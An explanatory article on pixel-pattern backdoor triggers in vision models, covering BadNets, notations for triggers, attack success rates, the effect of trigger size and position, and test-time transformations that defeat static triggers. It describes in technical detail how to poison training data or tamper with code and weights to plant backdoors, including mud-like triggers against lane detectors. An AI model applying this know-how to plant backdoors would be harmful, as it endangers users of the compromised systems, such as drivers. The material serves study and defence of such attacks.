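# Pixel-pattern backdoor triggers in vision models: trigger region, colour and transfer to perception tasks

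## What an image backdoor is

An image backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a vision model, a program that takes in a picture and outputs a description of it. The model works as its owner expects on ordinary pictures, but when a picture contains a feature the attacker has chosen, called the trigger, the model gives an output the attacker picked in advance. Such a model is called "backdoored" or, in some papers, "trojaned". The oldest kind of trigger, still a standard one in experiments, is the pixel-pattern trigger, a set of pixels with given positions and colours written over part of the image. It can be as small as one pixel.

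### Images, models and outputs

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel has three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for its amounts of red, green and blue. Black is (0, 0, 0), white is (255, 255, 255), and (102, 179, 92) is a muted green. Many experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, so it has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. A trigger of 3 by 3 pixels changes at most 27 of them, less than one per cent. Another common collection, MNIST, has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels with one number per pixel.

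A vision model is a function $f_\theta$ from such a list of numbers to an output. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters or weights, often many millions of adjustable numbers. Training sets them from examples. Each example pairs an image $x_i$ with a label $y_i$ that gives the right answer, a loss function $L$ measures how far the model's output is from that label, and the training program adjusts the weights, a little at a time, to make the total loss small:

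$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

A model can lower its training loss by using any feature that helps predict the labels, whether that is the outline of a cat's ear or a white square in the corner. The loss does not measure whether a label is true or whether the feature is a sensible reason for it. After training, developers test the model on images they kept out of the training set.

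A vision model's output depends on its task, and so does the attacker's aim. A classifier scores each class and labels the whole image with the highest-scoring one. An object detector produces a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class and a confidence. A lane detector typically gives a row of points along each lane line. A segmentation network gives every pixel a label, such as road, car or sky. In classification, the attacker's usual aim is one wrong class. For detectors and segmentation networks, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists hidden objects, shifted positions and wrongly labelled regions, sometimes with the rest of the output left intact. For a lane detector, the natural target is the position of the lane lines, since a misplaced line is the error that would matter for driving.

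### BadNets

Research on image backdoors began with a worry about outsourced training. Training a large network takes a lot of computing power, so many people pay someone else to do it or download a finished model. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied what a dishonest trainer could return. They assumed a customer who keeps some test images private and accepts the model only if its accuracy on them is high enough. This check can miss a backdoor because none of those images contains the trigger.

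The customer specifies the architecture (the number, size and arrangement of the layers) and would notice an extra network. This rules out an otherwise easy way to build a backdoored model, which is to run a second network that looks for the trigger alongside the one that does the real task, and let a last layer override the answer when the trigger appears. Gu and colleagues therefore had to find out whether a single standard network could do both jobs with only its weights changed.

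BadNets tested a backdoor on the handwritten digits in MNIST. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom-right corner of the image. The researchers first confirmed that this corner is always dark in the original images, so that no ordinary image would set off the backdoor by accident. They then copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger and a false label to each copy, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. With the single-pixel trigger, they tested all 90 combinations of a true digit and a different target digit.

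In the 2019 journal version by Gu, Liu and colleagues, the backdoored networks misclassified between 0.45% and 0.67% of clean digits, compared with 0.5% for a network without a backdoor. A difference that small is unlikely to make a customer suspicious. On digits with the trigger, the backdoored networks failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. A harder variant, in which the trigger made the network label each digit as the next one up (a 3 as a 4, and so on), still succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images. In that variant, poisoning a larger share of the training images made the backdoor more reliable but increased errors on clean digits, and poisoning 10% was already enough for the attack to work.

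MNIST is a toy problem, as Gu and colleagues say, and a corner that is always dark is about the easiest place to put a trigger. Their other test used photographs of US traffic signs and a detector with three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The triggers were a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. The aim was to make the detector label stop signs as speed-limit signs when a trigger was present.

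| Network | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs given as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues call the average clean accuracy comparable to the baseline, and for the square and the flower it is. The average hides something, though. With the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 12 percentage points, and a customer who checked class by class might well have noticed. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is a demonstration and can't give a success rate. (The same paper also reports that the backdoor partly survived retraining on Swedish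 signs.)

The BadNets recipe is still used as a benchmark. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (November 2026), a paper on networks that take other networks' weights as input, includes 200 CIFAR-10 classifiers with a BadNets backdoor. Each classifier was trained in the ordinary way on data that included images with a 3-by-3 white patch in the corner and changed labels.

### Counting success

The poisoning rate, one of three numbers that appear in nearly every experiment, is the share of training images that carry the trigger. Suppose a training set has 50,000 images in ten classes, and an attacker puts the trigger on 500 of them and changes their labels to "truck". The poisoning rate is then 500 / 50,000 = 1%.

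The test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 per class. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on images without the trigger. If the backdoored model classifies 9,150 of the clean test images correctly, its clean accuracy is 91.5%. If the same network trained on the same data without poison gets 9,200 right, the backdoor has lowered clean accuracy by half a percentage point.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test cases in which the model produces the attacker's chosen output. For example, if the attacker's chosen output is "truck" and 1,000 of 10,000 test images really are trucks, the ASR is measured on the other 9,000. If the model answers "truck" for 8,910 of those images when the trigger is added, the ASR is 99%.

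Papers differ on whether to leave out the trucks. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) excludes images that already belong to the target class. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of trigger designs, includes them and calculates ASR over a fully triggered set. Under that definition, a model that ignored the trigger would still score about 10% in this example by recognising trucks. An ASR of around 10% reported in *SoK* for a ten-class dataset is therefore best read as a complete failure of the backdoor. With 200 equally common classes, the same failure would score about 0.5%.

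The definition of poisoning rate also varies. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey, divides the number of poisoned images by the number of clean ones instead of by the whole set. The difference is trivial when 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned (1.01% against 1%), but when half the set is poisoned, the survey's formula gives 100% instead of 50%.

Real results look much like the invented ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with the BadNets trigger. Clean accuracy fell from 91.19% to 90.46%, and the ASR was 99.93%. Abad and colleagues used lower poisoning rates, from 0.5% to 2%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in almost all cases. The exception was a large network on a 200-class dataset, which lost about two points.

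Object detectors, lane detectors and segmentation networks each need their own definition of a successful attack, such as a missing box or a region with the wrong label. An attack success rate (ASR) of 90% on one task is therefore not directly comparable with 90% on another.

### What the attacker controls

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists control over training data, labels, source code, the model and test-time inputs as separate attacker capabilities. A pixel-pattern backdoor always requires some control over test-time inputs, because somebody has to put the trigger in the image. Experiments differ in how they assume the attacker gets the backdoor into the model.

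The weakest attacker can change only the training data. Zhu and colleagues describe an attacker who alters a public dataset before others download it, without knowing the architecture or loss function of the models they will train on it. Planting a backdoor this way is called data poisoning. In some papers, the attacker also cannot change the labels. NIST calls this setting more realistic and notes that it typically requires more poisoned images.

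An attacker may instead tamper with the training code. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov study an attacker who slips a change into the loss computation of a shared code library, but never sees the training data, the training run or the resulting model. The altered code adds the trigger to examples during training, so the stored dataset stays clean.

The remaining way to insert a backdoor is to alter the finished model. The dishonest trainer in BadNets could change the training process in any way and even set weights by hand, as long as the result passed the customer's test. Other attackers tamper with a model after honest training. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists changing stored weights and flipping bits in a running computer's memory among the known methods, and cites an attack that needs no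 data and puts a backdoor into a 200-class model in 73.3 milliseconds.

These differences determine what a defender has to inspect. Poisoned images are in the training set, where somebody might find them, but an attacker who tampers with the code or weights may leave the data clean. The differences also affect how to read the original result. Surveys classify BadNets as data poisoning, but Gu and colleagues report that in some MNIST runs they had to change the step size and batch size before training would converge, which an attacker who controls only the data couldn't do. This matters more for the history than for the threat, because later replications, including Zhu and colleagues', get near-perfect success by poisoning the data alone.

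### Backdoors and adversarial patches

A small printed pattern can also fool a model that nobody has tampered with. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) used optimisation to find a pattern that would push ordinary image classifiers towards "toaster" on many different images, at random positions, sizes and angles. They printed it as a sticker. One classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but with the sticker beside the banana, the same classifier answered "toaster" with 99% confidence.

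From the outside, an adversarial patch attack looks just like a backdoor. But a patch exploits weaknesses that normal training left in the model, while a backdoor trigger has no effect until someone has trained or edited the model to respond to it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conclude that pixel-pattern backdoors are a worse option for an attacker, who gets the same effect but has to change the model as well as the picture. Gu and colleagues point out that a backdoor lets the attacker choose the pattern freely. The trigger can be a plain yellow square, whereas the search that generates an adversarial patch determines how the patch looks.

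An experiment on backdoors should also show the trigger to a model without one. Gu and colleagues did this in a version of the traffic-sign test where the trigger was meant to cause any wrong label. The yellow square cut the accuracy of the network without a backdoor from 90.0% to 82.0%, while the backdoored network's accuracy on the same kind of triggered signs was 1.3%. The square does some harm by itself, but nearly all of the effect comes from the backdoor training.

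### Two questions about a trigger

The attacker chooses the trigger pattern, so researchers can vary it, and they do this in two ways. One is to change a property of the trigger before training. Abad and colleagues did this for size, position, colour and poisoning rate, training new models for every combination. They tested each model with the same trigger used in its training, so their results show which triggers a network learns easily.

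The other is to train with one trigger and test with an altered one. Li and colleagues put a 3-by-3 black and grey square in the bottom-right corner of CIFAR-10 images and trained classifiers on them in the usual way. The trigger was static, meaning that it had the same pixels, colours and position in every poisoned image. The ASR was 100% with the square in its original place, but fell below 50% when they moved it two or three pixels in the test images.

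On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Abad and colleagues found no noticeable difference between corners, as long as the trigger stayed in the corner used in training. But in Li and colleagues' experiment, shifting the trigger by a few pixels after training broke the attack more than half the time. The statement "backdoors are sensitive to position" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the experiment compared training positions or moved the trigger after training.

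Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* that when a camera captures a trigger, its position and appearance in the image may differ from those in the training set, and that this makes attacks with a static trigger far less effective.

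## Writing a trigger as a set of coloured pixels

A static trigger needs only a short description, such as nine white pixels in the bottom-right corner. A trigger is harder to describe when it can differ from one image to the next, because a camera has changed it or the attacker varied it on purpose. Researchers have written triggers as a picture mixed into the original, as a list of coloured pixels, and as a function that turns ordinary images into triggered ones. Some triggers fit one of these notations but not another.

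### Stamping with a mask

Li and colleagues call the step that puts a trigger into an image "stamping". It uses three arrays of the same size: the original image $x$, a picture of the trigger $t$, and a mask $\alpha$ whose entries lie between 0 and 1. The stamped image is

$$x' = (1-\alpha) \otimes x + \alpha \otimes t$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the formula applies to each pixel separately. A mask value of 0 keeps the original pixel, a value of 1 replaces it with the trigger's pixel, and a value in between mixes the two.

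Take an original pixel of (120, 130, 140), a bluish grey that could be asphalt, and a trigger pixel of (101, 67, 33), a dark brown. With $\alpha = 1$ the result is simply (101, 67, 33). With $\alpha = 0.5$ it is

$$0.5 \cdot (120, 130, 140) + 0.5 \cdot (101, 67, 33) = (110.5,\ 98.5,\ 86.5)$$

which, after rounding to whole numbers, is a greyish brown.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, used both kinds of mask against face recognition. In one attack they blended a Hello Kitty picture, or a picture of random coloured noise, over the whole photograph at a single value of $\alpha$. In another they pasted a picture of glasses onto the face, replacing the pixels under the glasses and leaving those under the picture's transparent part unchanged. They also gave a formula that covers both attacks, with $\alpha$ constant on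 the glasses and 0 on the transparent part. Setting the constant to 1 gives the pasted glasses, and using a picture with no transparent part gives the full blend.

Papers often speak of "adding" a trigger, but they don't always mean arithmetic addition. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), an attack on object detectors, does write one of its methods as literal addition, $x' = x + M \cdot t$, where the mask $M$ contains only zeros and ones. Addition would turn the asphalt pixel above into (221, 197, 173), a pale beige, although the trigger is dark brown. On a brighter pixel the sum can pass 255, and the program then has to cap it. Whether the trigger replaces the pixels or is added to them can affect the ASR. When Liu and colleagues trained and tested a detector with a 50-by-50-pixel trigger in the same corner, the ASR was 87% with replacement and 76% with the version of addition they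 tried.

### Location and appearance

Li and colleagues describe a trigger by its location and its appearance, which an experimenter can change separately. They draw the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel with a non-zero mask entry, which they call the minimum covering box. The trigger's location is the position of the box's bottom-right pixel. Its appearance is the colours of the trigger's pixels and their arrangement inside the box.

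Suppose a trigger has three white pixels, at row 28, column 31; row 30, column 29; and row 31, column 30. The box around them spans rows 28 to 31 and columns 29 to 31, so the trigger's location is the bottom-right corner, row 31, column 31, even though no trigger pixel lies there. Moving all three pixels two columns to the left changes only the location, while turning one of them grey changes only the appearance.

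"Appearance" in this definition includes colour, shape, size and viewing angle. Li and colleagues varied only the grey level, and they concede that appearance can change in too many ways for one simple rule to describe its effect. Liu and colleagues describe the trigger in more detail, with separate values for the position of its top-left pixel, its width and height, and the camera's viewing angle.

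The difference matters when a camera moves closer and the trigger grows. In Liu and colleagues' notation, this can be a change in size alone. In Li and colleagues' notation, the trigger's appearance changes, and usually its location does too, because the bottom-right corner of the box moves as the box expands. If the trigger is blended over the whole image, the box is the whole image, so the location never changes.

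### The set form

The stamping formula needs a trigger picture $t$, but some triggers have no single picture. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces BadLANE, an attack whose trigger is meant to resemble mud on the road or camera lens. Mud has no fixed outline, so the attack uses rules to draw a new pattern each time.

The first rule concerns colour. From a collection of mud pictures $\mathcal{M}$, they took the colour of every brown pixel and put these colours into a colour set:

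$$\mathcal{C} = \{(r, g, b) \in \mathcal{M} \mid \text{IsBrown}(r, g, b)\}$$

The second concerns position. A mask generator $G_m(w, h)$ produces an irregular scatter of positions inside a rectangle $w$ pixels wide and $h$ pixels high. A trigger then consists of $k$ pixels, each a position paired with a colour:

$$t = \{\,[(w_i, h_i), c_i] \;:\; (w_i, h_i) \in G_m(w, h),\ c_i \in \mathcal{C},\ i = 1, \dots, k\,\}$$

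All $k$ positions must be different, because otherwise the set could assign two colours to the same pixel. Colours may repeat, and neighbouring pixels need not have similar colours.

The coordinates in the set are relative to the rectangle, which a separate step places at a random location in each camera frame. The trigger region is therefore one small rectangle in any single image, but across the whole training set it could cover the entire frame.

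In Zhang and colleagues' notation for a triggered image, $x + t$, the plus sign only makes sense as replacing pixels, because the set contains their final colours. Literally adding those colours would make a grey road paler instead of muddy.

Only a small share of BadLANE's poisoned training images carried the brown pixel sets that the definition describes. Most carried patterns from a neural network that Zhang and colleagues trained to imitate the trigger under different weather and lighting. They also trained lane detectors without this network, which comes closest to testing the pixel sets on their own.

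### When a set and a mask agree

Every pixel set can also be written as a stamp. The mask has a 1 at each listed position and a 0 everywhere else, and the trigger picture has the listed colours at those positions. The rest of the trigger picture can have any colours, because the zeros in the mask remove them. Conversely, a stamp whose mask contains only zeros and ones can be written as a pixel set by listing each position that has a 1 and the trigger's colour there.

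In Li and colleagues' version, the mask has separate entries for red, green and blue, so it could replace only a pixel's red value. The asphalt pixel would then become (101, 130, 140), keeping the road's green and blue values, and the same trigger would give a different colour on a different road. To match the set form, the mask must treat all three channels alike. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025), a method for finding backdoors, avoids this problem by using a mask with one entry per pixel.

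Blending falls outside the set form for the same reason. The final colour depends on the picture underneath, whereas in the set form it comes only from $\mathcal{C}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the brown trigger pixel becomes (110.5, 98.5, 86.5) on asphalt, (178, 161, 144) on white and (50.5, 33.5, 16.5) on black.

Adding every possible mixture to the colour set would not capture a blended trigger, because the set does not record how each mixture depends on the underlying image. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the set would include all reds from 50.5 to 178, with similar ranges for green and blue. It would therefore allow the colour that results from blending over white paint to appear on black tyres, which the blend never produces.

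A trigger's colours can depend on its background even before any blending. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) describes a trigger with a fixed texture and a base colour that mixes a fixed grey with the average colour of the area it covers, so the trigger has no fixed set of colours.

### Counting patterns

The set form makes it possible to count how many different triggers an attacker's rules allow. Suppose the rules call for 3 pixels in a region of 4 by 4, with 2 colours to choose from. There are 16 × 15 × 14 = 3,360 ways to pick three different positions in order. Order makes no difference in a set, and three positions can be ordered in 6 ways, so this leaves 560 choices of position. Each of the three pixels can then take either colour, which gives $2^3 = 8$ colourings:

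$$\binom{16}{3} \cdot 2^3 = 560 \cdot 8 = 4{,}480$$

A trigger that sets $k$ pixels in a $w \times h$ region, each to one of $|\mathcal{C}|$ colours, has $\binom{wh}{k} \cdot |\mathcal{C}|^k$ possible patterns if every choice of positions is allowed. A trigger is static if the rules allow exactly one pattern.

Zhang and colleagues compared BadLANE with a BadNets-style static patch with the same number of pixels. Their camera frames were 1280 by 720 pixels, or 921,600 in total.

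| | Static patch | BadLANE's pixel sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the trigger | 900 | 900 |
| Region in one image | 30 × 30, bottom-right corner | 100 × 100, random place |
| Share of the region filled | 100% | 9% |
| Share of the frame covered | about 0.1% | about 0.1% |
| Colour | white | shades of brown |
| Possible choices of position within the region | 1 | up to about $10^{1312}$ |

The last figure is $\binom{10000}{900}$, a number with more than 1,300 digits. It is an upper limit because the mask generator makes irregular patches with gaps and cannot produce every possible scatter of pixels. It also excludes colour and placement. Allowing each pixel to be one of two shades of brown would multiply it by about $10^{271}$, and a 100-by-100 square fits into the frame in 733,401 positions.

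The two triggers cover the same area, so a difference in their success cannot be due to one hiding more of the road. But they differ in region, placement, density and colour, so we cannot tell which of these caused the difference by comparing only these two triggers.

Training can cover only a tiny fraction of the allowed patterns. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the lane dataset's 3,626 training images, or about 363, which is fewer than the 4,480 patterns in even the toy example. If a detector trained this way responds to new patterns, it must have learned something the patterns have in common.

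### Functions for the image and the label

A set of coloured pixels specifies how the image changes, but not the output the attacker wants. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov specify both with two functions. The function $\mu$ adds the trigger to an ordinary image, and $\nu$ takes the image and its correct label and returns the label the attacker wants. For the simplest backdoor, $\mu(x)$ overlays a fixed pixel pattern on $x$, and $\nu$ always returns the same class.

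Keeping the functions separate shows how much a backdoor's behaviour can vary while the trigger stays simple. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a network to read two-digit handwritten numbers and gave it two pixel-pattern triggers. One made the network output the sum of the digits and the other their product, so a picture of 73 became 10 or 21. The backdoored network gave the intended sum on 95.17% of triggered images and the intended product on 95.47%. A network without a backdoor scored about 10% and 1%. (The 10% is no sign of arithmetic. The experiment writes 4 as 04, and the digits of any such number add up to the number itself.)

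For a lane detector, $\nu$ might move every point of a lane line sideways by a fixed distance. The pixel pattern can stay the same for any task.

The notation has one more part, a yes-or-no test called $Bd$, which is 1 if an image contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. Gu and colleagues had a similar test in the original BadNets paper. With it, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov can state what a backdoored model $\theta^*$ is supposed to do:

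$$\theta^*(x) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } Bd(x) = 0 \\ \nu(x, y) & \text{if } Bd(x) = 1 \end{cases}$$

where $y$ is the correct label. For a static trigger, $Bd$ is easy to write. It checks whether each listed pixel has its listed colour.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assume that no ordinary image contains a pixel-pattern trigger, as in MNIST, where the corner is always dark. If some ordinary images do contain the trigger, the two lines of the definition assign different answers to similar images. The model can then be accurate at both tasks only if such images are rare.

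This assumption is harder to defend for BadLANE. Zhang and colleagues say they want the detector to respond once a frame contains a certain number of brown pixels, whatever the viewing angle. Taken literally, that test would equal 1 for a frame with a dirt verge or a brown van, since either could easily put 900 brown pixels into a 100-by-100 square. Yet accuracy on clean frames fell by no more than about two percentage points in their main experiment. Either such scenes are rare in the test set, or the trained detectors follow a narrower rule than "enough brown pixels".

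### Triggers that are not pixel sets

Abbasi and colleagues sort image triggers into patches, blends, image transformations, and semantic triggers, which are meaningful parts of the scene, such as a particular object. A set of coloured pixels describes patches well, but not the other three types.

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a transformation as the trigger, a slight warp of the image written as $\mathcal{W}(x, M)$, where $x$ is the original image and $M$ is a fixed field of small shifts. Each pixel of the warped image takes its colour from a nearby point in the original. If that point lies halfway between two pixels coloured (120, 130, 140) and (100, 110, 120), the new pixel is (110, 120, 130).

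The warp adds no colour of its own, and its effect depends entirely on the picture. It would not change a photograph of an evenly blue sky, because every pixel would take its colour from an identical neighbour. Neither a list of coloured pixels nor the stamping formula with a fixed mask and trigger picture behaves this way, but the warp is still a valid $\mu$. On CIFAR-10 it worked on 99.55% of triggered images.

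A trigger can also be a faint signal spread over the whole image. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) added a ramp that grows brighter from left to right. In a 28-pixel-wide MNIST image with a ramp strength of 30, the first column gains about 1 unit of brightness, the middle about 15 and the last 30. For traffic signs they used a wave pattern instead, because a ramp was hard to detect in such busy pictures.

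An additive trigger changes each pixel's value by a fixed amount, so there is again no fixed colour to list. It does not fit the stamping formula either, because stamping weakens the original image wherever it mixes in the trigger, while addition keeps the original at full strength. Chen and colleagues instead blended random noise into the image, which fits the stamping formula but still cannot be written as a set of coloured pixels.

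A single photograph of an object in a scene, such as a mug, can be written as a set of coloured pixels, but a photograph of the same mug from another side or in other light gives a different set. Liu and colleagues, who used a mug as their trigger, photographed it from several viewpoints and gave their mask a variable for the viewing angle, so their trigger is in effect several pixel patterns of the same object.

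Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a cruder pixel pattern to approximate a physical trigger, a toy Android figure. During training, $\mu$ represented the toy as green and yellow rectangles. They then tested the backdoor on photographs taken in a zoo.

Some semantic triggers need no $\mu$ at test time. If the trigger is a car in a rare colour, ordinary photographs of such cars already contain it, so the attacker does not have to alter the image or the scene. Only the test $Bd$ can describe this kind of trigger, and writing that test as a formula over pixels would be about as hard as building a car detector.

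### The patterns drawn and the inputs that work

The set form, like any formula for the trigger, also cannot determine in advance which images will activate the backdoor in the finished model, even when it describes the trigger exactly. It defines the patterns an attacker draws from, but activation depends on the model's weights.

A trigger can work best at a strength the network never saw in training. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues blended purple sunglasses into 57 training images at $\alpha = 0.2$, which makes them hard to see. At test time they used the same sunglasses at $\alpha = 1$, and the ASR was above 90%. For the brown and grey pixel from earlier, this would mean training on (116, 117, 119), nearly a neutral grey, and testing on (101, 67, 33). Barni and colleagues put their ramp on 30% of the training images of the digit 4. The network then classified 67% of other test digits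 as 4 when the ramp was at its training strength, and 90% when it was much stronger.

A network can also learn something other than the intended trigger. Nguyen and Tran report that networks trained in the usual way on warped images scored well on both clean and triggered tests, but tended to learn small pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself. The high ASR did not reveal this because every triggered test image also contained the artefacts.

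Some definitions bring the model in from the start. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, define a trigger as a function $\pi$ that meets two conditions for a given model $f$ and target label $y_t$:

$$d(\pi(x), x) \le \varepsilon_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\big(f(\pi(x)) = y_t\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon_2$$

Under the first condition, the triggered image must stay close to the original by some measure of distance $d$. Under the second, the model must almost always give the attacker's label. By this definition, a yellow square is not a trigger for a model whose output it doesn't affect, while any other small change that produces the target label reliably enough is a trigger, even if nobody trained the model to respond to it. They found many such changes in their experiments. A trigger defined as a set of pixels, by contrast, does not depend on the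 model.

The definition depends heavily on the choice of distance $d$. A white 3-by-3 patch on a black background changes nine pixels, so it is small if $d$ counts changed pixels. If $d$ is the largest change to any single pixel, the patch has the maximum size, and a faint blend over the entire image is smaller.

Liu and colleagues call the places where the trigger appears in the training images "insertion locations" and the places where it appears at test time "activation locations". An attacker can choose the insertion locations freely, but when a camera captures the trigger, the activation locations depend partly on the camera's position.

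## The trigger region: size, position and shape

The trigger region affects how easily a network learns a backdoor. If the trigger appears in a new position at test time, whether the backdoor still works depends largely on whether the trigger's position varied during training.

### Choosing a region before training

Abad and colleagues made a large comparison of trigger regions. Their trigger was a square of one colour, with a width of 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width, in one of the four corners or in the middle. They combined these 15 regions with three colours, four poisoning rates and three image collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the 200-class TinyImageNet. They used four convolutional networks, a type of network that scans an image with small filters: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. With five runs of each combination, they give a total of 11,120 backdoored models. (That total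 matches a full grid of 10,800 plus 320 models with two subtler kinds of trigger, so it seems to count green triggers on MNIST, which they say they did not run.)

Trigger size often affected the attack success rate (ASR) more than the poisoning rate did. The comparison is reasonably fair because doubling the trigger's width quadruples its area, and the poisoning rates also covered a factor of four, from 0.5% to 2%. With a black square in the bottom-right corner of CIFAR-10 images and a poisoning rate of 1%, increasing the square's width from 6% to 8% raised the ASR on ResNet from 40% to more than 90%. On GoogLeNet, a larger square in the top-right corner raised the ASR from about 10%, which is chance level, to more than 80%. Once the square was large, the poisoning rate made little difference.

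No position was best in every case. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, squares narrower than 8% failed in the middle of the image on every network except AlexNet, but at 8% the position hardly mattered. On TinyImageNet, by contrast, squares in the middle worked, while those in the corners had an ASR of around 0% in most cases and 40% at best.

Abad and colleagues suggest that this is because objects are centred in MNIST and CIFAR-10 but generally not in TinyImageNet. This explanation fits the MNIST results, since a square in the middle covers part of the digit. It is less clear why off-centre objects would make triggers in the corners fail almost completely.

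The training method may be part of the answer. Abad and colleagues froze most layers of pretrained networks, so training changed only the last layer and some layers that rescale numbers. Training therefore couldn't build a new filter for the trigger, and the network had to detect the square using features it already computed for ordinary photographs. When they froze AlexNet in the same way, the ASR was nearly 0%, and they had to retrain its last three layers to get a backdoor. They conclude that backdoors are easier to plant when a network is trained from scratch. Their results on size may therefore partly measure how large a square must be before frozen filters respond to it.

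Newer experiments have succeeded with small triggers outside the middle. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) used a 5-by-5 patch (about 8% of the image's width) on TinyImageNet, at a random location that stayed fixed for each attack. The researchers set the poisoning rate to the minimum that gave an ASR of about 90%. Most random locations are not in the middle, so the failure in the corners is not a general property of TinyImageNet.

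In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) used an even smaller trigger relative to the image. They trained a small convolutional network to imitate an expert driver in a simulated car race, with 96-by-96-pixel frames and five possible actions. The trigger was a red 3-by-3-pixel square in the top-left corner, 3% of the frame's width. They added it to 5% of the frames in which the expert accelerated, or 2.31% of all frames, and left every label unchanged. The trained network accelerated on 96.45% of triggered frames, compared with 30.80% without the trigger.

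*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested an attack on models that process both images and text. It varied the trigger's position (each corner, the centre or random) and its width (from 15 to 30 pixels). The attack remained effective in all 24 combinations of position and width.

### Single-pixel triggers

The smallest possible trigger region is one pixel. In BadNets, a single bright pixel was enough on MNIST, but it was in a corner that is otherwise always dark. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested a one-pixel trigger on ImageNet, which has more than a million varied photographs in 1,000 classes. They further trained a pretrained network using their altered loss code. Changing one pixel then made the network classify 99% of images as "hen", while clean accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.9%. A nine-pixel pattern had the same ASR and did not reduce clean accuracy.

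At the usual input size of 224 by 224, one pixel is 0.002% of the image, a far smaller share than that of the squares that failed in the corners of TinyImageNet images. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered loss code automatically balanced the backdoor against the main task. Their result shows that a network can learn a single-pixel trigger on complex photographs, but it doesn't show that poisoned data alone would be enough.

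A single pixel can also activate a more complicated behaviour. In another experiment, it switched a network from counting the faces in a photograph to identifying four chosen people. The backdoored network was right 62% of the time, compared with 4% for a network without a backdoor. The 62% figure is probably well below 99% because recognising people is hard, not because the network failed to detect the pixel.

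The minimum size of a trigger also depends on how much information it has to carry. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) studied triggers whose pattern and position vary from image to image. In one experiment on MNIST, a second network generated a different kind of pattern for each of the ten digits, so the attacker could choose any digit as the output. Triggers of 5 by 5 pixels worked on 100% of images with a clean accuracy of 99%, but smaller ones were less reliable and lowered clean accuracy. A single grey pixel would have had to indicate one of ten digits by its brightness, whereas the single pixel in BadNets only had to be present.

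### Moving the trigger after training

Li and colleagues trained VGG-19 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with a static 3-by-3 trigger in a quarter of the training images. Moving the trigger by two or three pixels at test time cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%.

Li and colleagues then tried two transformations that a defender could apply to every incoming image without knowing the trigger. One mirrors the image left to right, which moves a trigger from the bottom-right corner to the bottom-left. The other shrinks the image by a few pixels and distributes black padding randomly around it, so the trigger becomes slightly smaller and moves. The table gives the ASR for networks trained with a static trigger and for those trained with a trigger that the researchers had randomly mirrored, shrunk and shifted.

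| Change to the test images | Static trigger in training, VGG-19 | Static trigger in training, ResNet-34 | Varied trigger in training, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mirrored | 1.1% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Shrunk by 2 pixels and padded | 22.7% | 14.9% | 100% |
| Shrunk by 4 pixels and padded | 1.6% | 1.5% | 100% |

For the static trigger, mirroring almost eliminated the backdoor and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Shrinking by four pixels worked about as well but lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points on VGG-19 and 2.7 on ResNet-34.

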